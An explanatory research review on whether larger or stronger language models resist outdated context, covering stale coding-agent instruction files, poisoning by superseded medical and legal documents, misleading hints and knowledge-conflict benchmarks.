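# Do more capable language models resist misleading outdated context?

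## What does it mean for a language model to resist outdated context?

Large language models work from text supplied by people and programs, such as a question, search results, a project's files, or a team's standing instructions. Some of that text was correct when it was written but no longer is. Xu and Wu (2026) give a small programming example in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. A team's Python code reports its progress with `print`, and the team's instruction file for its AI assistant includes the line "Use print() for progress messages". The team later switches the code to `logging`, Python's standard module for such messages, but nobody updates the file. The assistant then sees one convention in the file and another in every module it opens. It resists the outdated instruction if it writes `logging`, but in Xu and Wu's trials the assistants mostly followed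 the file.

A stronger model knows more and reads more carefully, which might help it resist outdated context. Whether it does resist better depends on the information available to it and on what "stronger" means.

The *context* is all the text a model has at the time of a task: the prompt, retrieved documents, files, and the output of any tools it has run. *Parametric knowledge* is what the model can state without any document, using only its weights (the numerical parameters set during training). Training stops at some date, so parametric knowledge also goes out of date. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model answers. This remedy depends on someone keeping the documents up to date.

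A *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. It starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers write an *instruction file*, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that explains how to build and test the code, where things are and which conventions apply. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent detects this file at the start of a session and keeps its content in the prompt throughout. Code enters the context only when the agent opens it, so in the example the agent always sees the line about `print` but may not see the calls to `logging`.

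An *outdated document* is one that was correct when written but has since been superseded. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) takes its examples from medicine, law and software. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the decision behind four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. A legal memo from 2020 that relies on *Chevron* was sound at the time but would mislead a reader now.

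Outdated context differs from the invented falsehoods used in some of the best-known experiments on misleading text. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, asked models why magnets stick to a refrigerator door and added a hint that named a wrong option, that the door is smooth. Nobody ever had good reason to believe that, so even a little knowledge of magnets gives a model grounds to reject it. A model usually has fewer grounds to reject an outdated document, because the document is coherent, comes from a real source, and probably matches much of the model's training text from the same years. Outdated context also differs from a planted attack, in which somebody hides text in a web page or file to redirect the model.

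Useful resistance has to be selective, because a model should sometimes follow the document over its own knowledge. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023, past the training cutoff of the models it tests. In these cases the document is newer than the model's knowledge, and a model that relies on its memory writes code for an outdated version of the library.

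### What could give an outdated document away

One way a model could recognize that a document is outdated is from its own knowledge. A model that learned of the 2024 ruling in training can compare it with the memo that relies on *Chevron*. This works only for changes that happened before training ended and that people wrote about, which excludes most changes to a private codebase.

The text may also contain cues to its age, such as a date. A date alone doesn't show whether a guideline still applies, since one from 2009 may still be in force when one from last spring has already been replaced. The model also has to recall or infer whether anything has replaced the guideline. If the text states when the advice stopped applying, the model only has to compare two dates. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues treat publication date and applicability as different kinds of information.

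The context may also contain a conflicting source. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes trials in which a model completing Python code is given both the old and current versions of a helper function, with no label on either. The conflict shows that at least one version is wrong for the present code, but the model needs a further hint to tell which. The `print` example is easier in this respect because every existing module conflicts with a single line.

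Finally, the model may be able to check a claim against another source by opening the code or running something. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called pyflow whose AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The tests moved to a different folder in July 2026, but the line stayed the same. An agent that runs the command finds no tests there, so running it in effect checks the instruction, even if that wasn't its purpose. This evidence is easy to miss. In the run the paper illustrates, the agent had passed the output through a second command that trims it, so the shell reported success.

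Weng and colleagues built a condition that comes close to removing all four. They took 17 changes to function signatures (the list of arguments a function accepts) from five public Python projects, and showed the model only the old version of the function it had to call. In one case, the old function takes three arguments and the current one takes two. The prompt contains no dates or version labels, and the snippets are identified by neutral codes because an audit had found that the original identifiers could hint at which snippet was current. The model answers in a single completion, with no second source and nothing to run. Parametric knowledge hardly helps either, since without any snippet, each of the two models they tested produced the correct current call in only 1 of 17 cases.

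In that position, no model, however capable, can detect that the snippet is outdated. One commit earlier, the old form would have been correct, and the model would have received exactly the same input. It will therefore behave the same way in both situations and be right in only one. It can only apply a general policy of trusting documents, distrusting them, or answering with a warning that the call depends on the version. The warning may well be the best of these for the person who asked, but a model can give it without detecting that the snippet is old.

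### What counts as a stronger model

The studies measure capability in several ways. Samsami and colleagues compare sizes within a family, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters, which keeps much else roughly constant. Comparisons between model generations, or between a company's cheaper and more expensive models, are closer to the choice a user faces, but size, training data and training method may all change at once. A third measure is accuracy without documents, which tests parametric knowledge most directly. Researchers also vary the amount of reasoning, either by choosing a model that reasons at length before it answers or by changing the prompt. Ashik and colleagues, for example, told models to think before writing code or to review the code afterwards.

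These measures can rank the same models differently. Ahmed and colleagues asked twelve models 87 questions about recently changed medical advice, with no documents in the context. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 76% correctly, while DeepSeek-V3, its sibling without the long reasoning, answered 90% correctly. (They accessed both through hosted names, and the provider can change the version behind such a name.) MedGemma-4B, a small model with medical training, scored 68%, against 70% for Qwen2.5-72B, which has about eighteen times as many parameters. With only 87 questions, a two-point gap is too small to show that these two models differ in their knowledge of this subject. A study that finds an effect of "capability" may therefore have found an effect of knowing the topic, and capability and topic knowledge no longer go together when no model has seen the topic.

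It also matters whether a study measures if a model follows the document or if it gets the task right. Ashik and colleagues scored whether the code used the updated function at all, even clumsily, and separately whether the code that did so would run. Larger models used the updated function more often, but their code did not consistently run more often.

### Three measures, and what they leave out

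Ahmed and colleagues assembled 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answer had changed, each with one document that supports the old answer and one that supports the new. Their *poisoning rate* is the share of questions a model gets wrong after seeing the outdated document, among those it answers correctly without any document:

$$P_m = \frac{1}{|E_m|} \sum_{i \in E_m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_m(q_i, d_i, t_{\text{stale}}) \neq y_i^*\right]$$

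Here $E_m$ is the set of questions that model $m$ answers correctly unaided. Each question $q_i$ is paired with an outdated document $d_i$, and $t_{\text{stale}}$ is a date on which that document no longer applies. The model's answer is $\hat{y}_m$, and the correct current answer is $y_i^*$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A vague answer counts as wrong.

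Restricting the sum to $E_m$ separates errors caused by a document from errors caused by missing knowledge. It also means that each model is scored on a slightly different set of questions. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 56 eligible questions and the 70-billion-parameter version has 64, and a document may more easily change some of the larger model's extra answers. A difference between their poisoning rates may therefore partly reflect the different questions.

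The *applicability gap* comes from a stricter design. For 50 of the changes, official sources state clearly when the old advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues show the model the same old document twice, with the same question, answer options and instructions, and alter only the date on which the question is supposed to arise. If $R_m(1)$ is how often the model gives the document's answer while the document is valid, and $R_m(0)$ how often it does so after the document has lapsed, then

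$$G_m = R_m(1) - R_m(0)$$

A model that switches every time scores 1, while one that always follows the document or always ignores it scores 0.

For code, Weng and colleagues use the *stale-reference rate*, where $n$ is the number of outputs:

$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\#\{\text{outputs that call the function in its old form}\}}{n}$$

They compare the text of each output with the old and current call patterns, without running the code. An output can match neither pattern, so they report the share of correct current calls separately. When given no snippet, for example, both models had a stale-reference rate of zero but produced the correct call only once in 17 attempts.

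Looking only at the rate at which a model rejects outdated documents can mislead in the same way. In a hypothetical example, two models each see 100 current and 100 outdated documents.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows current documents | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Follows outdated documents | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Rejects outdated documents | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
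| Difference between the two rates of following | 65 points | 20 points |

B rejects more outdated documents than A, so it would clearly outscore A on a test made only of outdated documents. But B also rejects 70 of the 100 current ones. B is rarely misled mostly because it tends to reject documents in general, whereas A's behaviour depends heavily on whether the document is still accurate. A has better *discrimination*, which Ahmed and colleagues discuss as selective trust.

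Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is right whenever it follows a current document or rejects an outdated one. A is then right in 165 of the 200 cases and B in 120. If $p$ is the outdated share of all documents, A is right in $95 - 25p$ per cent of cases and B in $30 + 60p$ per cent, so B overtakes A only when $p$ exceeds $65/85$, or about 76%.

### How common outdated references are in real instruction files

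Researchers have measured nothing close to 76% in instruction files. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) randomly sampled 356 of 4,420 public repositories (project folders with their full history of changes) that contain such files. The sample included 612 instruction files. They checked these with DOCER, a tool built for README files, without adapting it. DOCER extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, constant, script or path, then searches for that name in the source code as it was when the instruction file was first added and as it is now. A name counts as stale if it was present then but is missing now, and as noise if it was missing both times.

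The checker extracted 29,454 candidate names, of which 18,048 occurred in the code at the earlier moment. Of these, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared. They came from 82 repositories, or 23.0% of the sample (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 27.2%), and the median affected repository had one. For example, an instruction file in the dagu project named a function, `runDAGs`, that was no longer in the code, apparently because of a rewrite of the user interface.

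The 23.0% is a rough estimate, and Treude and Baltes treat it as a sign that the method works, not as a precise prevalence. One of them inspected 50 of the 230 by hand and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms (often ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code) and 6 unclear. If the same proportion held throughout, about 147 of the 230 would be genuine. The figure could also be too low, because the checker misses names that developers added in later edits of the file and looks only for names that have disappeared. It can therefore miss an outdated convention, such as the line about `print`, which refers to a function that Python still has.

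Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked a narrower kind of statement on a larger scale. They looked at 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. They could not find about 5% of the paths, and after reviewing samples by hand they estimate that 2.2% are real errors, compared with 3.5% in README files. Some of those errors were there when the line was first written. When code had moved and made a mention outdated, developers had fixed the mention in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit as the move.

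Many instruction files have not been edited since they were created. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of 6,145 agent configuration files had exactly one commit in their history, though the files' median age was only four months. Instructions also go out of date in well-staffed projects. Xu and Wu found from the project history of Supabase, a software company, that one file kept directing agents to version 18 of React, a library for building web interfaces, for 13 days after the company moved its dashboard to version 19.

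For an agent, the rate per repository matters more than the rate per reference, because the agent loads the whole file every time. One outdated line among fifty good ones stays in every session's context until somebody edits it, though it does harm only if the task leads the agent to use it.

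## Do larger models resist false statements that contradict what they know?

Larger models in a family generally recall more facts from training, and a false sentence in a prompt should be less likely to override a fact that the model recalls firmly. If so, larger models should resist false context better, at least on subjects they have learned. Several experiments support this, nearly all of them using falsehoods that the researchers invented.

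### Misleading hints in multiple-choice questions

In December 2024, Samsami and colleagues published what they describe as the first empirical evidence that larger models resist misinformation better. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral. The false hints, like the one about the refrigerator door, simply named the letter of a wrong option. The models start from different accuracies, so the study compares relative losses:

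$$\text{relative accuracy drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy without hint} - \text{accuracy with false hint}}{\text{accuracy without hint}}$$

The larger model in each family had the smaller average drop across the benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, Llama with 8 billion parameters fell from 68% to 14%, a relative drop of 79%. The 70-billion version fell from 82% to 58%, a relative drop of 29%. The Mistral pair differed much less, with drops of about 58% and 49%.

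Lucky guesses would create some difference even between two equally resistant models. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answer still guesses right a quarter of the time, and it loses those correct guesses if it follows a false hint. Suppose each Llama model kept every answer it knew and followed the hint on all the others. Scores of 68% and 82% would then mean that the models knew 57% and 76% of the answers, and their scores would fall by 16% and 7% in relative terms. The observed gap was 50 points, so lucky guesses explain only a small part of it, and the smaller model mostly gave up answers it knew.

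The averages hide large differences between subjects, as the accuracies of the two Llama models show.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 size | No hint | False hint | True hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 8B | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| | 70B | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 8B | 68% | 14% | 100% |
| | 70B | 82% | 58% | 99% |
| Logiqa2 (logical reasoning) | 8B | 55% | 29% | 87% |
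| | 70B | 71% | 32% | 98% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8B | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| | 70B | 42% | 3% | 100% |

On GPQA, where even the 70-billion-parameter model was often guessing, the false hint eliminated nearly all its correct answers. On Logiqa2, the larger model had the larger relative drop in accuracy in all four model families. Both results suggest that size helps mainly when it gives the model a firm answer to compare with the hint. But accuracy is an imperfect guide to how firm a model's answers are. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 66% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description, and a false hint reduced its score to 3%.

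### Did the larger models just ignore hints?

Samsami and colleagues also gave the models true hints, to check whether larger models resisted false hints only by ignoring all hints. With true hints, accuracy rose to nearly 100% on most benchmarks. On MMLU, the larger Llama scored 99% with a true hint and 58% with a false one, while the smaller Llama scored 100% and 14%, so the larger model was better at telling true hints from false ones. On GPQA, both models followed almost any hint, true or false.

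A second control used a prompt with instructions to choose a wrong answer. Larger models generally complied more often, which is further evidence that they use the prompt. The Gemma models mostly failed to comply at either size. This control also partly measures knowledge, because a model must be able to identify the right answer to avoid it reliably.

The third control addressed the possibility that larger models might have memorized leaked test questions in training. Samsami and colleagues removed the question from MMLU items and left only the answer options. All the models except the smallest Gemma still scored well above chance. A Llama model deliberately trained on the test items also beat chance, but so did DCLM-7B, which had no prior exposure to MMLU, so the options themselves evidently contain clues. This makes leakage a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since these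 trials contained no false hints. The researchers concede that memorization may still contribute.

The paper also includes a few full answers. One question asks what the Python expression `x << 3` gives when `x` is 1, with a hint pointing to 3. The smaller Llama correctly described the operation as shifting the binary digits three places to the left, but miscalculated the result as 4 and then chose the hinted 3 instead. The larger Llama rejected the hint and calculated the correct answer, 8.

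Another hint paired a true statement, that Heapsort (a sorting method) builds its internal structure in linear time, with a false one, that this step dominates the total running time. The smaller model accepted the false statement, while the larger one worked through both phases of the algorithm and got the right answer.

In both examples, the larger model could derive the answer from what it knew about the operation or the algorithm. Such reasoning helps much less with outdated documents, because a model cannot deduce from first principles that a medical society changed its advice last spring.

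### Why larger models can resist falsehoods and still copy more

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, examined the pull of the context more finely. They measured *contextual entrainment*, the tendency of a model to favour a token (a word or part of a word) because it has appeared in the context. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or *logit*, before it converts the scores to probabilities. For a token $t$, the effect of the context is

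$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{no context})$$

A typical prompt is "The capital of Germany is", preceded by a false statement ("The capital of Germany is Munich"), a related truth about another country's capital, an irrelevant truth ("Dolphins are mammals") or a random word ("Telescope"). The study measures how much each of these raises the model's score for the distracting word it contains, such as Munich or Telescope.

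Across seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the boost $E$ followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

A negative exponent $b$ means that the boost shrinks as models grow. The signs were the same in a second family, Pythia.

| Context | $b$, Cerebras-GPT | $b$, Pythia | Boost at 111M (Cerebras) | Boost at 13B (Cerebras) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
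| False statement | −0.330 | −0.258 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related truth | −0.135 | −0.089 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant truth | +0.091 | +0.078 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | +0.217 | +0.156 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

With an exponent of −0.33, a model with ten times the parameters shows a little under half the boost from false statements. With an exponent of +0.217, it shows about 65% more boost from random words. Over the whole range of model sizes, the boost from false statements fell by a factor of four, while the boost from random words more than doubled.

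Kukreja and colleagues explain this by two tendencies that both strengthen with size. Larger models are better at picking up and repeating patterns in their context, and better at suppressing text that conflicts with stored knowledge. "The capital of Germany is Munich" conflicts with stored knowledge, so suppression can outweigh copying. The word "telescope" makes no claim, so there is nothing to suppress and only copying remains. This explanation fits the outputs, but the researchers did not look for the two tendencies inside the networks.

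The fourfold figure can make the larger models seem more resistant than their answers show. After a false statement, the smallest Cerebras model favoured the false answer over the correct one by 5.53 logits on average. The 6.7-billion-parameter model still favoured the false answer, by 0.11 logits. Only the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the correct answer, by 1.03 logits, which corresponds to odds of less than 3 to 1.

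Despite the doubling for random words, the correct answer still led the random word by 8.24 logits in the largest model, compared with 5.54 in the smallest. The largest model copied more, but its correct answer had a bigger lead to begin with.

If this explanation is right, larger models would be more likely to copy false statements about material that no model has learned, such as the functions of a private codebase. They have no stored knowledge with which to suppress such statements, so greater size would strengthen only the copying. Kukreja and colleagues did not test this case.

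### Confidence and plausibility

In an earlier study, *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) examined what determines whether a model answers a given question from its own knowledge or from a passage that contradicts it. They took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer, and edited that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene or, at the extreme, Blob Lawnface.

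Models adopted the edited answer less often the further it was from their own. They also followed the passage less often when they had given their unaided answer a higher probability. Ten extra percentage points of probability lowered the rate of following the passage by about 4.5 points in the subject with the strongest effect and by about 1 point in the subject with the weakest.

Both findings fit the idea that models resist false statements better when their knowledge is firm. General capability predicted resistance less well. Without a passage, GPT-4o and Claude Opus answered similar shares of the questions correctly, 47% and 46%. But when the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the passage's answer 61% of the time and Opus 31%. GPT-3.5, which answered considerably fewer questions correctly on its own, did so 63% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.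 Opus still used correct passages, and both it and GPT-4o followed about 90% of those that contradicted a mistaken answer of their own. The twofold difference between GPT-4o and Opus came from something other than the amount of knowledge, presumably how the companies trained the models.

GPT-4o's confidence also contained useful information that its answers did not reflect. Wu and colleagues put its confidence in its answers with and without the passage on a common scale, then kept whichever answer ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct passage more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

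### What later studies changed

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026), a replication and the broadest recent test of model size, tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Other prompts covered athletes' sports, authors, companies and languages. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and how often they gave it (1 would be perfect agreement).

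The replication also shows that a study can easily mistake a model's ignorance for deference to the prompt. When the prompt contained no false statement, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest recalled 53%. No Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters could name any of the books' authors, so when one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it isn't abandoning a correct answer. Larger models therefore appear more resistant partly because they know more, an effect the poisoning rate is designed to exclude.

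Besides size, post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also affected how often models gave memorized answers. It raised the rate by 21 percentage points on average in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than either. With the question-and-answer format above, the 14-billion Qwen3 never gave the memorized capital. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the memorized capital 95% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues tested raw text completions rather than the usual chat format, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use. Even so, a ranking of models by resistance may depend heavily on one choice of phrasing.

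In one study, larger models resisted false statements about code less than the smallest model did. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On questions about capitals and Olympic winners, the larger models kept to their own knowledge more. For code, the researchers had each model solve a Python exercise, then falsely told it that a function it had used was deprecated (no longer recommended) and asked again. All three models mostly kept using the function, but the two larger ones followed the false notice more often than the smallest.

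A deprecation notice is partly an instruction, and larger models tend to follow instructions better, as the second control by Samsami and colleagues also suggests. Greater size may therefore increase reliance on either memory or context, depending on whether the text reads as a factual claim or as a rule for the task.

Studies also disagree directly about factual claims. On ConflictBank, a 2024 collection of 533,000 claims with supporting evidence, larger models were more susceptible to conflicting information than smaller ones in the same family, according to the summary in *MillStone* (2025). Reasonable-sounding conflicts close to what the model knew also caused more confusion than plain factual errors. The results may differ partly because ConflictBank supplies evidence for its claims, while a hint that only names a wrong letter does not.

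The finding about plausibility has held up better. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that models rely more on their own knowledge when the context is less plausible, and that they still use a document even when told to rely only on what they know.

### Why an outdated claim is harder to resist

Most of the evidence for resistance comes from cases where the model knew the right answer and the false one had little support in its training data. But an outdated recommendation may have more support there than its replacement. A larger model that absorbs more of its training text absorbs more of the old advice too, which could also lead it to reject a correct document written after it was trained.

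Without context, the largest Cerebras model favoured the correct answer over the false one by 2.10 logits on average, and a false statement in the context cut that lead by 1.07. If a mixture of old and new sources in training had left the current answer with a lead of only 0.5, a cut of the same size would make the model favour the outdated answer, even with no change in its general ability to suppress falsehoods.

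Both influences in *ClashEval* probably make outdated context harder to resist. A model is likely to be less confident about something that changed recently, so it more readily accepts the context over its own answer. The old value, such as a superseded dose or an earlier version number, also often looks reasonable.

Real documents also support their claims with explanation, unlike a one-line hint. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced their single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim, all 31 models followed the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The researchers note that their tests exclude facts that change over time.

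The size and age of the tested models are another reason for caution. The largest model in the entrainment study has 13 billion parameters, the largest in the replication has 32 billion, and the commercial models in *ClashEval* date from 2024 or earlier. Current models know far more, which should help them resist invented falsehoods. That knowledge may help much less when the document was once correct. Ahmed and colleagues found no systematic effect of model size with real outdated documents.

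## Do stronger models resist real documents that have gone out of date?

Larger models do not reliably resist real recommendations that have gone out of date. Ahmed and colleagues found that one outdated line about medicine made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 abandon 91% of its correct answers, compared with 66% for the 8-billion version. GPT-5.5, a much newer model from OpenAI, abandoned 89% in medicine. In software, the larger Llama abandoned fewer correct answers than the smaller one. The prompt used for the Llama models told them to follow the document, so their figures partly measure how well they follow instructions. When other researchers also included the current document in the context, the larger Llama was harder to mislead than the smaller one.

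### How the experiment works

The benchmark has 87 questions on medicine, 100 on law, 60 on software and 70 on platform policy, all based on official sources. One kind of reversal in it concerns beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Doctors used to prescribe them routinely after a heart attack, even when the heart still pumped normally, and official guidance later withdrew or narrowed that advice. A question about this would go through four steps (the wording of the question is illustrative):

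1. The model receives only the question, for instance whether such a patient should routinely take a beta-blocker, and answers in its own words.
2. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, compares the answer with the old and the current reference answers and labels it current, superseded or unclear. Only if the label is "current" does the question count towards this model's poisoning rate.
3. The model receives the question again, now with one line above it: the words "Most current retrieved documentation", a year, and the old recommendation. The prompt adds, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation".
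4. The judge labels the new answer. Any label other than "current" counts as poisoning.

The "document" is a single dated sentence. Its content comes from a real source, but it lacks the explanation and detail of a real guideline. Its label is also false, because better documentation now exists. A full guideline might mislead models more, as the longer passages did in the replication by Fouilhé and colleagues, but it might also contain more clues to its age.

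The results depend on GPT-4o's labels, which Ahmed and colleagues checked in two ways. A model from a different family relabelled 840 medical answers and agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two PhD students labelled 200 answers from all four domains without knowing GPT-4o's verdicts. They agreed with each other on only 76%, and a separate review settled the 48 disagreements. GPT-4o matched the final human label for 92.5% of the answers overall, but for only 84% of those on platform policy.

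The judge, GPT-4o, most often erred by labeling an unclear answer as current, which it did eight times. When the prompt includes an outdated document, this mistake hides a failure and pushes the poisoning rate down. When it doesn't, the mistake pushes the rate up by counting a question that the model never clearly answered. In medicine, where the gap between the Llama models is 25 points, the judge was right 96% of the time, so its errors probably don't explain the gap.

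### Larger models lost more in medicine and less in software

Each cell in this table gives the poisoning rate, then how many questions the model answered correctly without the document and how many of those it still answered correctly with it.

| Domain | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% (51 → 12) | 85% (55 → 8) | 66% (56 → 19) | 91% (64 → 6) |
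| Law | 62% (55 → 21) | 61% (54 → 21) | 20% (60 → 48) | 35% (75 → 49) |
| Software | 35% (48 → 31) | 25% (48 → 36) | 29% (38 → 27) | 17% (42 → 35) |
| Platform policy | 54% (37 → 17) | 41% (39 → 23) | 42% (48 → 28) | 41% (51 → 30) |

In both families, the larger model had the higher rate in medicine and the lower rate in software. Law and policy showed no consistent pattern. In law, family mattered more than size, since both Qwen models lost about three-fifths of their correct answers and both Llama models lost far fewer.

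Most of these differences between model sizes are small given the number of questions. In a rough test that treats the two models' questions as independent samples, only the Llama gap in medicine is clearly larger than chance would produce. The improvement in software is more believable because it appears in both model families, but it is based on 38 to 48 questions per model.

The larger Llama also had eight more correct medical answers than the smaller one that the document could overturn. If it knew everything the smaller model did and the document overturned all eight extra answers, it would still have lost 50 of the 56 shared answers (89%), while the smaller model lost 37 of them. The extra answers therefore explain little of the gap, unless the two models knew quite different things.

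The larger and smaller models faced the same 317 questions, so the number of correct answers each one kept can be compared directly. Without documents, the larger Llama answered 232 questions correctly and the smaller one 202. With the outdated line in the prompt, the larger model still got 120 of those right and the smaller one 122, so the larger model's 30-answer lead disappeared. The larger Qwen model answered 196 correctly without documents and kept 88 of those answers, while the smaller one answered 191 correctly and kept 81.

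Without documents, stronger models were more accurate about recent changes. All twelve models in the wider comparison scored between 88% and 100% on 33 medical reversals that were already years old when the open models came out. On the 87 recent reversals, scores ranged from 61% for the smaller Qwen to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. These scores measure only knowledge, however, and the Llama results show that models may lose most of that accuracy when given an outdated line.

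Accepting a document can be the right response, so Ahmed and colleagues repeated the medical test with the current recommendation in place of the old one. Four of the six models they tested this way gave the current answer to all 87 questions, and the other two missed one each. The larger Llama had answered 23 questions wrong without a document, and it corrected all of them when given the current recommendation. The smaller Llama corrected 32 of its 33 wrong answers.

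The difference between these two rates roughly measures how well a model tells current medical advice from outdated advice. The larger Llama accepted 100% of corrections and lost 91% of its correct answers when given outdated lines, a difference of 9 points. For the smaller Llama, the difference was 31 points (97% and 66%). The larger Qwen also had a smaller difference than its smaller counterpart, 15 points compared with 21. The two rates in each pair come from different questions, and the second includes some vague answers, so the exact differences mean little. But under this prompt, the larger models clearly did no better than the smaller ones at telling current medical advice from old.

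### GPT-5.5 knew nearly all the answers and still gave them up

In June 2026, the researchers ran the test on GPT-5.5 and described this run as a stress test. Without documents, the model answered 92% to 100% of questions correctly, depending on the domain. When given the outdated line, it changed 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law (26%), 2 of 18 in software (11%) and 2 of 15 in platform policy (13%).

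The medical result is the most certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 94%. GPT-5.5's result was about the same as that of a 2024 Llama model that knew far fewer of the answers. This is evidence against the idea that models resist misleading text when they know the right answer, although a correct answer doesn't show how confident the model was in it.

Outside medicine, GPT-5.5's rates are all lower than the larger Llama's. That could be a real improvement, but the samples are tiny, and their confidence intervals together span about 3% to 40%. The software and policy questions also came from an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark.

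### Were the models only doing as they were told?

If the user's prompt tells a model to follow the document over its prior knowledge, it does what the user asked when it repeats the document. A poisoning rate measured with that prompt therefore depends on both how far the model treats the document as accurate and how well it follows instructions.

The paper doesn't state which prompt GPT-5.5 received. According to its appendix, the behavioural tests used one fixed wording for the instruction, which makes the instructed version likely, but the entry for GPT-5.5 lists only accuracies and counts. The result is much more worrying if GPT-5.5 did not receive the instruction, because with it, 74 out of 83 may largely show a well-informed model doing what its user asked.

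Following the instruction can't explain all of the errors. With no instruction and no "most current" label, the outdated line still overturned 30% of the smaller Llama's correct medical answers and 37% of the smaller Qwen's. The instruction was also the same in every domain, yet the larger Llama kept 35 of its 42 correct answers in software and only 6 of 64 in medicine. Something about the medical questions made the outdated advice more likely to change the answer. Perhaps the models were less confident in their medical answers, but the experiment didn't measure that.

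The researchers ran this test without the instruction only on the 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, so every comparison of poisoning rates between small and large models comes from the instructed prompt. This is the main weakness in the evidence on capability. Larger models generally follow instructions better, which may explain the rise from 66% to 91%. The rise may therefore be weak evidence of how a large model treats an outdated document when nobody has told it what to trust.

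The scoring could also penalize a good answer. A model that reported the old recommendation but warned that it might have changed could be labeled "unclear", which counts as poisoning. This was probably rare, since in 65 of 71 failures in a similar run with the two small models, the model simply stated the old recommendation.

### When the current document is there too

A search usually returns several pages, so it may return an outdated page along with its replacement. *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with questions generated from changes in Wikipedia. For example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook listed his team as the Los Angeles Clippers in the July 2024 version and the Denver Nuggets in the August version.

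Three models received 10,000 such questions. The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prioritize the most current information. A model could also say it was unsure, so the percentages of right and wrong answers below don't add up to 100%.

| Passages in the context | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current + related but useless | 93% right, 4% wrong | 90% right, 5% wrong | 80% right, 4% wrong |
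| Current + outdated, ordered by relevance | 83% right, 10% wrong | 68% right, 17% wrong | 56% right, 22% wrong |
| Current + outdated, newer first | 90% right, 6% wrong | 71% right, 16% wrong | 42% right, 34% wrong |
| Current + outdated, newer last | 75% right, 14% wrong | 64% right, 19% wrong | 70% right, 9% wrong |

The larger of the two Llama models was clearly better at resisting outdated passages. The two models did almost equally well when given the current passage and a useless one. When an outdated passage replaced the useless one, the larger model's score fell by 10 points and the smaller model's by 22. The number of passages stayed the same, so the drop came from the outdated content and not from extra text.

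The order of the passages also mattered, and its effect differed between models. The small Qwen model got 42% right when the newer passage came first and 70% when it came last, so it seemed to favour whichever passage came last. Both Llama models did better with the newer passage first. With the newer passage last, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was only five points behind the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and it gave fewer wrong answers.

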